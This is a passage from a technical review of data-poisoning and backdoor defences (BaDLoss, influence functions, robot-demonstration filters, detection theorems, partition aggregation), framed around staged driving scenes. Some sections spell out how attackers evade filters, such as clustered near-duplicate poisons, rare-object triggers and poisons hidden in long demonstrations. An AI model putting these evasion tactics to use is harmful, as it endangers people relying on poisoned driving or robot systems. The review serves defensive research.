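The anomaly score is the average distance from this vector to the trajectories of the 50 nearest probes. The developer deletes the 40% of examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

Alex and colleagues tested BaDLoss and six other defences against seven simultaneous attacks on CIFAR-10, where the poisons made up about 8% of the training set, and six on German traffic signs, where they made up about 10%. The table shows four of the defences. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then the average attack success rate.

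| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% / 81.1% | 97.1% / 89.2% |
| Activation clustering | 91.8% / 83.2% | 97.8% / 88.8% |
| Spectral signatures | 90.8% / 46.4% | 96.6% / 80.8% |
| Low-loss removal | 90.7% / 63.9% | 97.1% / 86.2% |
| BaDLoss | 88.4% / 8.0% | 94.8% / 10.3% |

BaDLoss did far better than the other three. The next best, a filter that checks images for unusual frequencies, cut the attack success rate to 28.5% on CIFAR-10, but it deleted so much data that accuracy fell to 9.8%, no better than guessing.

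The row for low-loss removal reports a modified version of anti-backdoor learning. Alex and colleagues found the unlearning stage unstable, so they instead deleted the 15% of examples with the lowest loss and retrained. Spectral signatures also deleted 15%. BaDLoss deleted more than twice as much data, which may explain part of its lead.

BaDLoss deletes 40% of the dataset, which also guarantees a high sacrifice rate. With 8% of the data poisoned, it must delete at least 35% of the clean images even if it catches every poison. Against single attacks, most of which poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, the minimum is about 39%, and average accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.1%.

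Only one of the seven attacks was clean-label. It added faint stripes to images of one class. When this was the only attack, BaDLoss did not reduce its success rate, which went from 19% to 20% on CIFAR-10 and from 57% to 61% on traffic signs. When the other attacks were also present, BaDLoss reduced the clean-label attack's success rate from 45% to 34% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 2% on traffic signs. Spectral signatures did better than BaDLoss against the lone attack on traffic signs, reducing its success rate to 7%, but not on CIFAR-10. These results give little reason to expect that BaDLoss would find staged scenes.

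Random probes can also miss rare cases. In the example of a million clips with 2,000 overturned lorries, 250 random probes would include an average of 0.5 lorry clips, so most genuine lorry clips would have no similar probe to be compared with. Alex and colleagues warn that BaDLoss may be more likely to flag examples from small classes, whose trajectories are less stable. A developer could deliberately choose rare cases as probes, but would first have to make sure that nobody had staged them.

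### A provable bound on outlier removal

Experiments can only test a filter against attacks that someone has thought of. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) instead calculated the most damage any attack could do to a simple classifier trained after outliers are removed from the data.

Their filter deletes an example if it is too far from the average of its class, or too far from that average along the line that joins the averages of the two classes. The attacker knows the filter and the clean data. For $n$ clean examples, the attacker can add $\varepsilon n$ poisons anywhere in the region $F$ that the filter allows. The argument has four steps:

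1. If the dataset is large enough, the average loss on new data is about the same as the average loss on the clean training data.
2. Losses are never negative, so adding the loss on the surviving poisons can only increase the total.
3. The developer trains the model that minimises this total, so the total is no higher than it would be for any other model $\theta$.
4. For a fixed $\theta$, the worst attack puts every poison at the permitted point where the loss is highest.

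The average loss on new data is therefore at most about

$$\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

If some model fits the clean data well and has a low loss everywhere in the permitted region, no attack can do much damage.

Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed that the filter knows the true class averages. They tested two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, with poisons equal to 30% of the clean data. The error was guaranteed not to exceed 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals, and the worst attack they found caused an error of 4%. Film reviews were much easier to attack because they contain many irrelevant words, which an attacker can exploit while keeping the poisons close to the class average. Poisons equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%.

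A real developer has to estimate the averages from the poisoned data. On the digits, this made little difference when the poisons were 5% or less. At 30%, the poisons shifted the averages so far that the filter let through examples that did much more damage, and the error reached 40%.

Staged scenes fall largely outside this guarantee. It limits the average loss on ordinary data, which a backdoor hardly changes. It also requires a convex loss, which has no false minima where training could get stuck, and a neural network's loss isn't convex. The most important assumption for driving data is that deleting clean outliers has little effect on the model. The calculation assumes the developer trained on all the clean data, including what the filter removed. That may be reasonable for handwritten digits, but it is less so for driving data, where the clean outliers include overturned lorries.

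### How coordinated poisons defeat these filters

A year later, the same three researchers showed that an attacker who plans for filters can get past many of them at once. Koh and colleagues tested five filters. Two used distance from the class averages, one was the high-loss rule, one deleted examples far from their nearest neighbours, and one deleted examples that did not fit the main directions of variation in the data. Adding poisons equal to 3% of the clean data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%. Earlier attacks, designed without filters in mind, all failed against these defences.

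The new attacks used coordinated poisons, placed close together so that they would pass a filter that checks for near neighbours. To get past the high-loss rule, Koh and colleagues first chose a bad classifier, then looked for poisons that it would fit well. Training on the poisoned data produces something like that classifier, so the poisons have a low loss.

The attacks targeted linear classifiers and aimed to lower overall accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. The attacker also knew the clean data, the test set and the training method, and could place each poison precisely. Someone who arranges objects beside a road has much less control, but can easily produce a cluster of similar examples. The nearest-neighbour filter measured the distance from each example to its fifth-nearest neighbour, so it would tend to keep six nearly identical recordings. A staged corner on a busy road could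 produce that many in minutes. A genuine accident that one car uploads as a single clip would have no near-duplicates, so the filter could remove it.

### Influence functions

The loss on an example shows how well the model fits it, but not how the example changed the model. Measuring that directly would mean removing the example, retraining and comparing the two models, which for a million clips would take a million training runs. An influence function estimates the effect of removing each example from a single trained model.

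Suppose that training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L(\theta)$ over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $w$, so that training minimises $L(\theta) + w\,\ell(z, \theta)$ instead. At the new minimum $\theta_w$, the gradient (the vector of slopes with respect to each parameter) must be zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta_w) + w\,\nabla \ell(z, \theta_w) = 0$$

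Differentiating with respect to $w$ and setting $w = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_w}{dw} + \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta_w}{dw} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and therefore how far the parameters move in response to a small change to the loss function.

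The developer then chooses a test quantity $f$, such as the loss on a particular test image. By the chain rule, its sensitivity to the weight on $z$ is

$$\frac{df}{dw} = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

Removing $z$ is the same as setting $w = -1/n$, so removal changes $f$ by about $-1/n$ times this value.

The influence estimate can be close to the true value in a model with one parameter. Let the parameter $\theta$ be the average of 100 numbers, which minimises the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$ summed over the numbers $x$. If one number is 10 above the average, the formula predicts that removing it will lower the average by 0.100, and the actual decrease is 0.101.

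The approximation is less reliable for neural networks. Its derivation assumes that training has reached a proper minimum, which may not be true. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries, so practical methods compress the gradients or leave the Hessian out. The formula also applies to only one example at a time. If an attacker supplies 100 similar clips, removing any one of them may change almost nothing because the model can learn the same association from the other 99. The sum of their individual scores can therefore be a poor estimate of the effect of removing all 100.

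### A filter needs a target

An influence score depends on the test quantity, and the obvious choice, loss on clean test data, works poorly for finding backdoors. Suppose a small model estimates the probability that a picture shows a lorry from two yes-or-no inputs, whether the picture contains a lorry shape and whether it contains an orange barrel, which is the trigger. Both weights start at zero, so the model gives every picture a probability of 0.5.

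A staged clip shows a lorry next to a barrel and has the correct label, "lorry". With the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier, its gradient with respect to the two weights is $(-0.5, -0.5)$. A clean test picture of a lorry without a barrel has the gradient $(-0.5, 0)$. Leaving out the Hessian, the influence of the staged clip on the clean picture's loss is

$$-\big[(-0.5)(-0.5) + (0)(-0.5)\big] = -0.25$$

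The negative sign means giving the clip more weight lowers the loss. By this measure, the poison is a useful training example, because it teaches the model to recognise lorries.

Now suppose the test picture shows a barrel on an empty road, with the label "no lorry". Its gradient is $(0, 0.5)$, and the influence of the staged clip is $+0.25$, so the same clip now appears harmful. But the developer has to test the model on a barrel without a lorry to see this, and a developer who knew to do that would already know the trigger.

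A genuine clip of a lorry that overturned next to a barrel would have the same inputs and label as the staged clip, so it would get the same scores. Even with the right target, this filter finds examples that teach the harmful association, whether or not an attacker supplied them.

The 2022 paper *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* uses influence estimates to find which test case an attack targets. This could help a developer who doesn't know the trigger, but only if the cases they examine include a triggered one.

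### Influence scores for robot demonstrations

Robotics researchers already use influence-based methods to choose training data, but to remove clumsy, failed or irrelevant demonstrations rather than poisons. A demonstration may contain hundreds of steps, so each method must combine the influence of individual steps into a score for the whole demonstration.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, base the score on whether the trained robot succeeds. They let the robot attempt the task $m$ times and give each attempt $j$ a result $R_j$ of $+1$ for success or $-1$ for failure. They then estimate $I(b, a)$, the influence of demonstration step $a$ on the probability of the action that the robot took at step $b$ of an attempt. Leaving out a factor for length, the score of a demonstration $\xi$ is

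$$\text{score}(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R_j \sum_{b \,\in\, \text{attempt } j}\ \sum_{a \,\in\, \xi} I(b, a)$$

A demonstration's score rises if training on it makes the actions in successful attempts more likely, and falls if it makes the actions in failed attempts more likely. The developer deletes the demonstrations with the lowest scores.

One experiment in CUPID closely resembles a search for a clean-label poison. A robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. Every demonstration was successful, but horizontal pulls appeared more often with a white background, so the robot learned to rely on the background. In tests against a white background, it often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, knocking that book down, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. CUPID removed half the demonstrations, mainly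 horizontal pulls against white, and success rose to 84%.

Influence scores can find correct demonstrations that teach a harmful correlation. But the tests used the white background throughout, so CUPID could use the robot's failures to identify those demonstrations. A developer searching for a backdoor wouldn't have those failures to work from. Agia and colleagues ran 25 attempts for each task on the real robot. If a trigger appeared in one attempt in a thousand, the chance of seeing it in 25 attempts would be only 2.5%.

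Another experiment shows how the choice of test affects whether a filter keeps rare demonstrations. The robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and one third showed it being picked up and repositioned. Agia and colleagues then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. A robot trained on all the data always slid the bin and always failed. After CUPID removed many of the sliding demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. Two methods that score a demonstration's quality did worse because they gave low scores to the less common technique, whose movements varied more. If the tests had used the original bin, CUPID would have had no sliding failures to count against the sliding demonstrations.

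*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares demonstrations with a small validation set of good ones. It leaves out the Hessian and measures how closely the gradient of each training step matches the gradient of each validation step. Each training step gets the score of its best match, because a step that teaches grasping shouldn't score lower for differing from one that teaches reaching. A demonstration's score is the average of its steps' scores.

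One simulated test used 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a drinks can in a bin. The method kept half the data, and 99.4% of the steps it kept came from successful attempts. The robot trained on this half succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best alternative method. For a real robot grasping a banana, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%. Choosing single steps instead of whole demonstrations gave worse results. It picked many similar grasping moments and dropped reaching movements and less common ways of doing the task.

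Averaging over a whole demonstration could also hide a poison. Suppose an operator performs a 200-step task well except for ten poisoned steps. If the ordinary steps score 0.8 and those ten score 0, the average falls only from 0.80 to 0.76. An operator whose demonstrations end up in the validation set could hide poisons even more effectively, because similar poisons in the training set would then score highly.

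*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is finding data in a large existing collection that will help with a new task. It predicts performance by adding up a score for each piece of data. One way to estimate the scores is to train robots on many random subsets and see which pieces the better robots tended to be trained on. For larger models, it differentiates through the whole training process to calculate how performance changes with the weight on each piece. It scores whole demonstrations or sections of them because scores for single steps are too noisy. To avoid running a robot for every test, it measures performance by the loss on a few demonstrations of the new task.

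In simulation, Dass and colleagues kept the top 10% of the data. Across 50 tasks, this improved on the best earlier method by about 10%. On one task examined in detail, the selected data produced seven times the success rate of the full dataset, which included many poor attempts. The researchers also noticed that the highest- and lowest-ranked data usually looked alike, often showing the same robot in the same setting, and probably differed in the actions. A person reviewing the rejected clips may therefore see nothing wrong with them, whether they contain a bad movement or a poison.

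*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) scales up CUPID's approach to models with billions of parameters that learn many tasks together. It compresses the gradients and approximates the Hessian, which cuts the computation for 50 tasks from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26. A single ranking would favour tasks with large gradients, so *ATHENA* ranks each demonstration twice, by its influence on its own task and by its influence on all the other tasks. It then converts both ranks to numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies them.

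In simulation, a model trained on half of 2,500 demonstrations did as well as one trained on all of them. Both succeeded about 43% of the time in standard scenes, and in randomised scenes the model trained on half succeeded 17.3% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the model trained on all. On six tasks with real robots, removing a selected third of the demonstrations raised success from 60% to 68%, while removing a random third lowered it to 50%.

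Multiplying the ranks favours demonstrations that help with many tasks. A demonstration that ranks best for its own task (1.0) but average for the others (0.5) scores 0.5, which is lower than the 0.56 for one that ranks 0.75 on both. A demonstration of a rare situation that matters for only one task could therefore lose its place to a more generally useful one.

None of the main experiments on these four methods includes an attacker. The methods removed demonstrations that were failed, clumsy, redundant or unsuited to the test conditions. A poisoned demonstration that completes its task well has none of these faults unless the test includes the trigger.

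## Why a planted pattern can be indistinguishable from a rare natural one

All the filters described so far can delete genuine examples along with poisons. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that better engineering alone cannot fix this. They treat a trigger as another feature of the data, like a background or a hat, and say that no procedure can separate it from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack.

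### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues generated images of hats and pasted them onto ImageNet photographs of cats, keeping the correct label, "cat". A network trained on these photographs tended to answer "cat" when the researchers put a hat on something else. A photograph of a cat in a hat is unusual but believable, and a filter that deleted the poisons because they contained hats would also delete genuine photographs of cats in hats.

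In another demonstration, they left the training data unchanged. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary network answer "tennis ball". They also cite an earlier finding that antlers have the same effect for the class "deer" in CIFAR-10. The antlers are the better example because "deer" is the wrong label for a dog with antlers, while a picture with an added tennis ball does contain a tennis ball.

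The antlers work like a trigger, but no attacker put them there, so the data contains no poisons. An example is a poison only if an attacker arranged it, and neither the image nor the label shows whether one did.

### What a theorem adds

These demonstrations illustrate the argument but don't prove it. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result. The detector is given the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data, and only has to detect whether an attacker has replaced some of the examples. If the number of possible examples is infinite, every such detector does no better than random guessing for some combination of clean data and attack.

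If the number of possible examples is finite, the theorem gives a minimum size for the training set. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, a detector would need at least $10^{3697}$ images in the format of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

Knowing what clean data looks like isn't enough to detect poisoned data. Suppose clean pictures are drawn evenly from an enormous list of possible pictures, and the attacker's are drawn from a secret thousandth of that list. The two sources are very different, but the detector has no information about which thousandth the attacker chose. A sample of the attacker's pictures therefore looks like a sample from the whole list until pictures start to repeat, and no real dataset is large enough for that to happen.

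The theorem rules out a detector that works against every attack on every kind of data, but Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in particular situations. The limit also doesn't apply if clean and poisoned examples can never be identical. A computed noise pattern that no camera would record might come close to meeting that condition, but a staged tyre doesn't, because a car could record the same scene after a real accident.

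### Four assumptions behind existing filters

If every filter needs an assumption, the developer has to check whether staged scenes satisfy that assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by four assumptions. The last column of the table applies each assumption to a staged scene.

| Assumption | Defences that rely on it | Does it hold for a staged scene? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons and clean examples have separate representations | Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE | Uncertain, because the label is correct and training has less reason to separate them |
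| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small change to the image | Methods that search for a small change that flips the output | Often not, because a billboard or trailer can fill much of the frame |
| Poisons do not improve accuracy on clean examples | Inverse self-paced learning, a filter by Jin, Sun and Rinard | Usually not, because a staged lorry clip is also a useful example of a lorry |
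| The features a model needs appear in more examples than the attacker can supply | Training models on separate parts of the data and letting them vote | Not for rare cases, where a few staged clips can outnumber the genuine ones |

A filter that relies on the first assumption can also pick out a genuine group, such as the lorries in snow. Khaddaj and colleagues consider the fourth assumption unrealistic for real datasets because many features that matter for accuracy appear in only a few examples.

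### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

They replace these assumptions with their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a hat", and a feature's support as the training examples that have that property.

Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with the feature when the training set contains exactly $k$ other examples with it. The output they use is the margin, which is the score for the example's given label minus the highest score for any other label. The strength of the feature is the change in output from adding one more example:

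$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

Their example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, because one extra photograph can noticeably improve accuracy on that breed. Sky and grass are weak features because another photograph of either has little effect on accuracy.

There are two arguments for expecting a trigger to be strong. First, a model trained without any poisons should not give the attacker's answer when it sees the trigger, and a model trained on all of them should, so the output must rise steeply at some point as poisons are added. Second, if some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger itself, so a defence would have no reason to look for the attacker's feature first.

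Nobody can list every possible feature, so the detector searches for groups of examples instead. The developer trains 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. For every example $z$, they then fit a set of weights, one for each training example $i$, so that adding up the weights of the examples in a given half predicts the margin on $z$. If $w_z(i)$ is the weight of example $i$, the strength of the feature shared by a group $G$ of $p$ examples is about

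$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z \in G}\Big(\underset{i \in G}{\text{average}}\; w_z(i) \;-\; \underset{i \notin G}{\text{average}}\; w_z(i)\Big)$$

In other words, the detector looks for a group whose members raise the model's confidence on one another more than other examples do.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this estimate is close to the true strength if the weights predict the margins accurately. They also prove that the poisons are exactly the group with the highest value if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature with the same number of examples. Finding that group exactly would take too long, so they start from random groups of various sizes and swap examples in and out as long as the value improves. They repeat this thousands of times and delete the 10% of examples that appear most often in the resulting groups. The proof doesn't cover this approximate search.

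The detector was tested on CIFAR-10 against eight attacks, four with wrong labels and four with correct ones. With the detector applied, no attack succeeded more than 3.6% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The table shows the success rates of the four clean-label attacks.

| Poisons | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
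|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images with a mark, 1.5% | 15.7% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Altered images with a mark, 5% | 58.6% | 45.4% | 0.7% | 46.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Intact images with a mark, 5% | 26.1% | 23.6% | 9.2% | 18.5% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Intact images with a mark, 10% | 50.6% | 44.8% | 24.7% | 44.1% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

(The paper defines the attacker's budget as a share of the whole training set. But 10% of CIFAR-10 is an entire class, and these poisons all came from one class, so the rates for clean-label attacks may be shares of that class.)

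The last two rows are closest to a staged scene, because the attacker added a mark to otherwise unaltered images. Spectral signatures and inverse self-paced learning both did worse on these than on the altered images, while the strongest-feature detector still worked. But the mark was a digital pattern that looked much the same in every image. A real object's appearance varies with light and distance, so its examples may support one another less.

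One failure during the tests shows how much detection depends on the share of the data used to train the networks. In an attack with 5% mislabelled poisons, networks trained on half the data had already learned the trigger completely, so adding another poison changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. The strength scores separated poisons from clean images with an AUROC of 0.61, not much better than chance. When the researchers trained on 30% of the data instead, the AUROC rose to 0.99. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisons, but a developer wouldn't know that.

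The method also needs a model that takes little compute to train. Each of these networks took about 40 seconds to train, and training 100,000 of them took about a day on 16 graphics processors.

### When the detector would choose a school bus

American school buses have a stop sign on an arm that swings out while children get on and off, and drivers must wait until it folds away. Suppose a driving model decides whether the car may pass a stationary bus. If it were trained without clips of extended arms, it would treat the bus like any other parked vehicle, so each such clip could change its output a lot.

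In a hypothetical dataset, 100 genuine clips of stop arms raise the average margin on such scenes from −1 to 2. Another 100 clips are staged and show an overturned lorry next to an orange barrel. The model can already recognise the lorry, so adding these clips raises their average margin only from 3 to 3.5. If both margins rise linearly with the number of clips, the stop arm has a strength of 0.03 per clip and the barrel 0.005, so the detector would flag the genuine stop-arm clips.

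A dataset with 10,000 stop-arm clips would probably avoid this, because the model would learn the rule long before seeing half of them. The features most at risk are therefore decisive ones with few examples, and developers often ask the fleet to collect clips of these features.

Khaddaj and colleagues reasonably argue that a strong natural feature could serve as a trigger. Someone could hold a stop sign beside a parked bus to make a car wait. But the car is supposed to wait for that sign, and deleting the clips that teach this would remove the correct behaviour. It would be safer to use the detector to show a reviewer which features have the most influence, since a person can tell that a stop sign should matter and an orange barrel shouldn't.

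Detectors that examine a trained model instead of its training data have a similar problem. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) notes that a class with strong or unique features can get a high detection score in a model with no backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) suggests that such false alarms may often reflect real weaknesses, because a clean model can learn an accidental correlation that an attacker could later exploit.

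### Why a model has to learn from single examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why a developer who deletes everything unusual may lose more than a little accuracy. Feldman's model divides the data into many subpopulations, or kinds of example, such as lorries on their sides in snow. A few kinds are common, but most are rare, and nobody knows in advance how common each one is. For many kinds, the training algorithm can't work out the label from the other kinds.

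Suppose a kind of scene appears once in a training set of $n$ examples. It may make up about one in $n$ of the scenes the model will meet in use, so that learning it prevents a meaningful number of errors. Or it may be a fluke that will almost never happen again. A single example can't show which it is. Feldman proves that the expected error is at least

$$\text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of single examples that the model gets wrong}$$

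Here a "single example" is the only one of its kind in the training set, and "gets wrong" refers to the model's answer on that example after training. The factor $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the kinds that appear exactly once:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a kind. The full theorem has similar terms for kinds that appear twice or more.

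For example, suppose that for every kind with a frequency of $1/n$, there are 100 kinds with a frequency of $1/(100n)$. A kind in the more common group has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, compared with about 1% for a kind in the rarer group. So about 27% of the single examples come from the more common group, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.28/n$. The model has to fit all the single examples to benefit from that 27%.

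Feldman also works through a standard long-tailed distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A model that didn't fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the lowest possible rate, which is around 15% for ten classes of equal size.

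The proof depends on the model's assumptions. For real networks, Feldman also has to assume that learning one example helps with others of the same kind. In driving data, learning one kind of example may also help with other kinds. A network trained on thousands of upright lorries may recognise some overturned ones even if its training data contains none, so leaving out an overturned example would reduce accuracy less.

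Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for the effect in real networks in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They gave each image a memorisation score, which measured how much more likely a network was to label the image correctly if it had trained on it. They estimated these scores by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of images at random.

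They also found 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, on which accuracy depended noticeably on particular memorised training images. For 1,298 of these, accuracy depended on just one training image. The most strongly memorised training images were a mixture of unusual but valid pictures, outliers and label errors, as the theory predicts.

Memorisation doesn't always help. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) reduced memorisation by assigning a random label to each training image and penalising the network when the label could be predicted from its activations. On ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5%, to 68.5%, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, even a mild penalty lowered it. The researchers suggest that memorisation is useful when a dataset has too few examples of some of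 its contents. Rare driving scenes fit that description better than common ones do.

### How the same capacity helps an attacker

A network that can learn a rare case from a few examples may also be able to learn a trigger from a few poisons. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define a model's memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs it could label in any way while still labelling clean data correctly. They prove that a backdoor of the kind they study is possible if this capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker, and impossible if it is zero.

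A linear classifier has spare capacity when clean data vary in only some of its input dimensions. If they vary in only 50 of 1,000 dimensions, the other 950 have no effect on clean accuracy, and an attacker can use any of them for a trigger. The number of poisons needed depends on the model's complexity and the desired success rate, and doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so a larger dataset makes the poisons a smaller share of the data but doesn't necessarily prevent the attack.

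These proofs assume that the poisons have wrong labels and that training fits every example, so the model must learn the trigger. When a staged lorry is correctly labelled, a model with spare capacity can learn the barrel too, but it does not have to.

Experiments also suggest that a few poisons are not always enough. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 attacks that flipped the labels of examples in particular subgroups. Larger models were generally more vulnerable. In one subgroup of 314 online comments, with two poisons for every clean example, accuracy fell by 2 percentage points in the smallest language model and 82 in a larger one. But in the smallest subgroups, accuracy fell by only 4 points on average for the comments and 9 for photographs of celebrities. The models apparently didn't extend what they learned from those few poisons to the rest of the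 subgroup. A handful of staged clips might fail for the same reason.

An attacker's choice of object makes the overlap with rare cases worse. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* that a trigger of a given size works best in the direction where clean data thin out fastest. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) likewise finds that attacks work best in directions where clean data vary little. Both results are for relabelled poisons. If they carry over to physical objects, an attacker should choose something that rarely appears in ordinary recordings. An orange barrel on a building site would be a poor choice, because many clips would show barrels without lorries. With an unusual object, fewer clean clips would contradict the planted pattern, but the poisoned clips would also lie at the edge of the data, where the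 rare real cases are.

### Information from outside the images

The indistinguishability argument applies to what the images and labels contain. A developer often knows more about a clip, such as who recorded it, where, and how many similar clips came from the same place. If these details are independent of what the clip shows, they change the odds that it is staged as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{staged} \mid \text{clip, details})}{P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{clip, details})} = \frac{P(\text{staged})}{P(\text{genuine})} \times \frac{P(\text{clip} \mid \text{staged})}{P(\text{clip} \mid \text{genuine})} \times \frac{P(\text{details} \mid \text{staged})}{P(\text{details} \mid \text{genuine})}$$

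If staged and genuine clips look the same, the middle ratio is 1 and the images don't help tell them apart, but the last ratio can still be large.

The earlier dataset had 100 staged lorry clips and 1,900 genuine ones, so the odds that a lorry clip was staged were 1 to 19. Suppose all the staged clips came from one corner in one week, and only 20 genuine clips came from a place recorded that often, where traffic was passing a real accident. Among clips with this pattern, the odds of being staged are 5 to 1. Deleting all of them would remove 20 of the 1,900 genuine clips. The developer could also check road or police records first.

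For a vehicle fleet, location is usually the most useful detail for telling a planted pattern from a natural one. An attacker could stage the scene at 20 corners, but would have to set it up 20 times. For videos filmed at home, the contributor matters more, but an attacker with several accounts could hide the pattern more easily than one who has to move a lorry between corners.

Waiting to see whether the scene recurs may be the best way to avoid filtering out a rare natural pattern like the stop arm. Unrelated cars in many towns will keep recording stop arms, while a staged combination of lorry and barrel should appear only where the attacker arranges it. But a genuine accident may also happen only once. If there is no reliable record of it elsewhere, the developer can't tell it from a staged one and has to decide whether losing a real case would be worse than keeping a poison.

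Examples of the trigger in use would help even more. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender can recover the rule that sets off a wrong-label backdoor if they have as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that do and don't set it off. The defender repeats the attacker's training procedure on those examples, which would come from deliberate testing or from investigating incidents. For a car, that might mean looking for an object that was present each time it braked for no reason. Once the developer suspects orange barrels, they can add clips of barrels without lorries, which should weaken the association whether or not anyone planted it.

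## Guarantees from training separate models on separate parts of the data

Partition aggregation limits how many models the poisons can reach, so the developer doesn't have to find them, as a filter must. The developer splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each part, and combines the models' predictions by vote. An attacker who supplies a few clips can corrupt a few models, but the others may still outvote them.

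For each answer, the developer can calculate a certified radius, which is the number of training examples that an attacker could insert or delete without changing that answer. The calculation's only assumption about the attack is a limit on its size, so the result holds whatever the poisons look like.

### From the vote gap to a certified radius

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the standard version, which has three steps:

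1. Use a fixed rule, called a hash function, to turn each training example into a number, and assign the example to one of $k$ parts according to that number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Show each new input to all $k$ models and return the answer with the most votes.

The hash depends only on the example, so inserting a clip changes only one part. Training also has to be reproducible, so that a model comes out the same if its part hasn't changed. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples before training and fix the random seeds.

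Suppose the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$. One inserted clip affects at most one model. At worst, that model switches from the leader to the runner-up, which shrinks the gap by two votes. After $r$ insertions, the gap is still at least $n_1 - n_2 - 2r$, so the answer cannot change as long as

$$r \leq \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}$$

For example, suppose a developer trains 250 models, and for some scene 150 vote "brake", 60 vote "continue", and 40 vote for other actions. The gap between the top two actions is 90, so 45 corrupted models could produce a tie at 105 votes each. The certified radius is 45 if the tie-breaking rule favours "brake" and 44 if it favours "continue".

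Inserting or deleting a clip counts as one change. Altering a clip counts as two, a deletion and an insertion, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts.

The calculation also works if the developer's data already contain poisons. If the vote is 150 to 60 and the attacker inserted no more than 45 clips, models trained without those clips would also have chosen "brake", even if the input contains a trigger. However, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the protection against backdoors assumes the trigger doesn't already work on models trained on clean data. If those models mistake a dog with antlers for a deer, the guarantee only means that models trained on the poisoned data will make the same mistake.

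A radius applies to a single input, so a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate the radius in advance for scenes that contain it. But a car could count the models' votes on whatever its cameras see and drive more cautiously when the vote is close.

### Results on images

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The median radius in the table is the attack size at which half the test images still have a correct and guaranteed answer.

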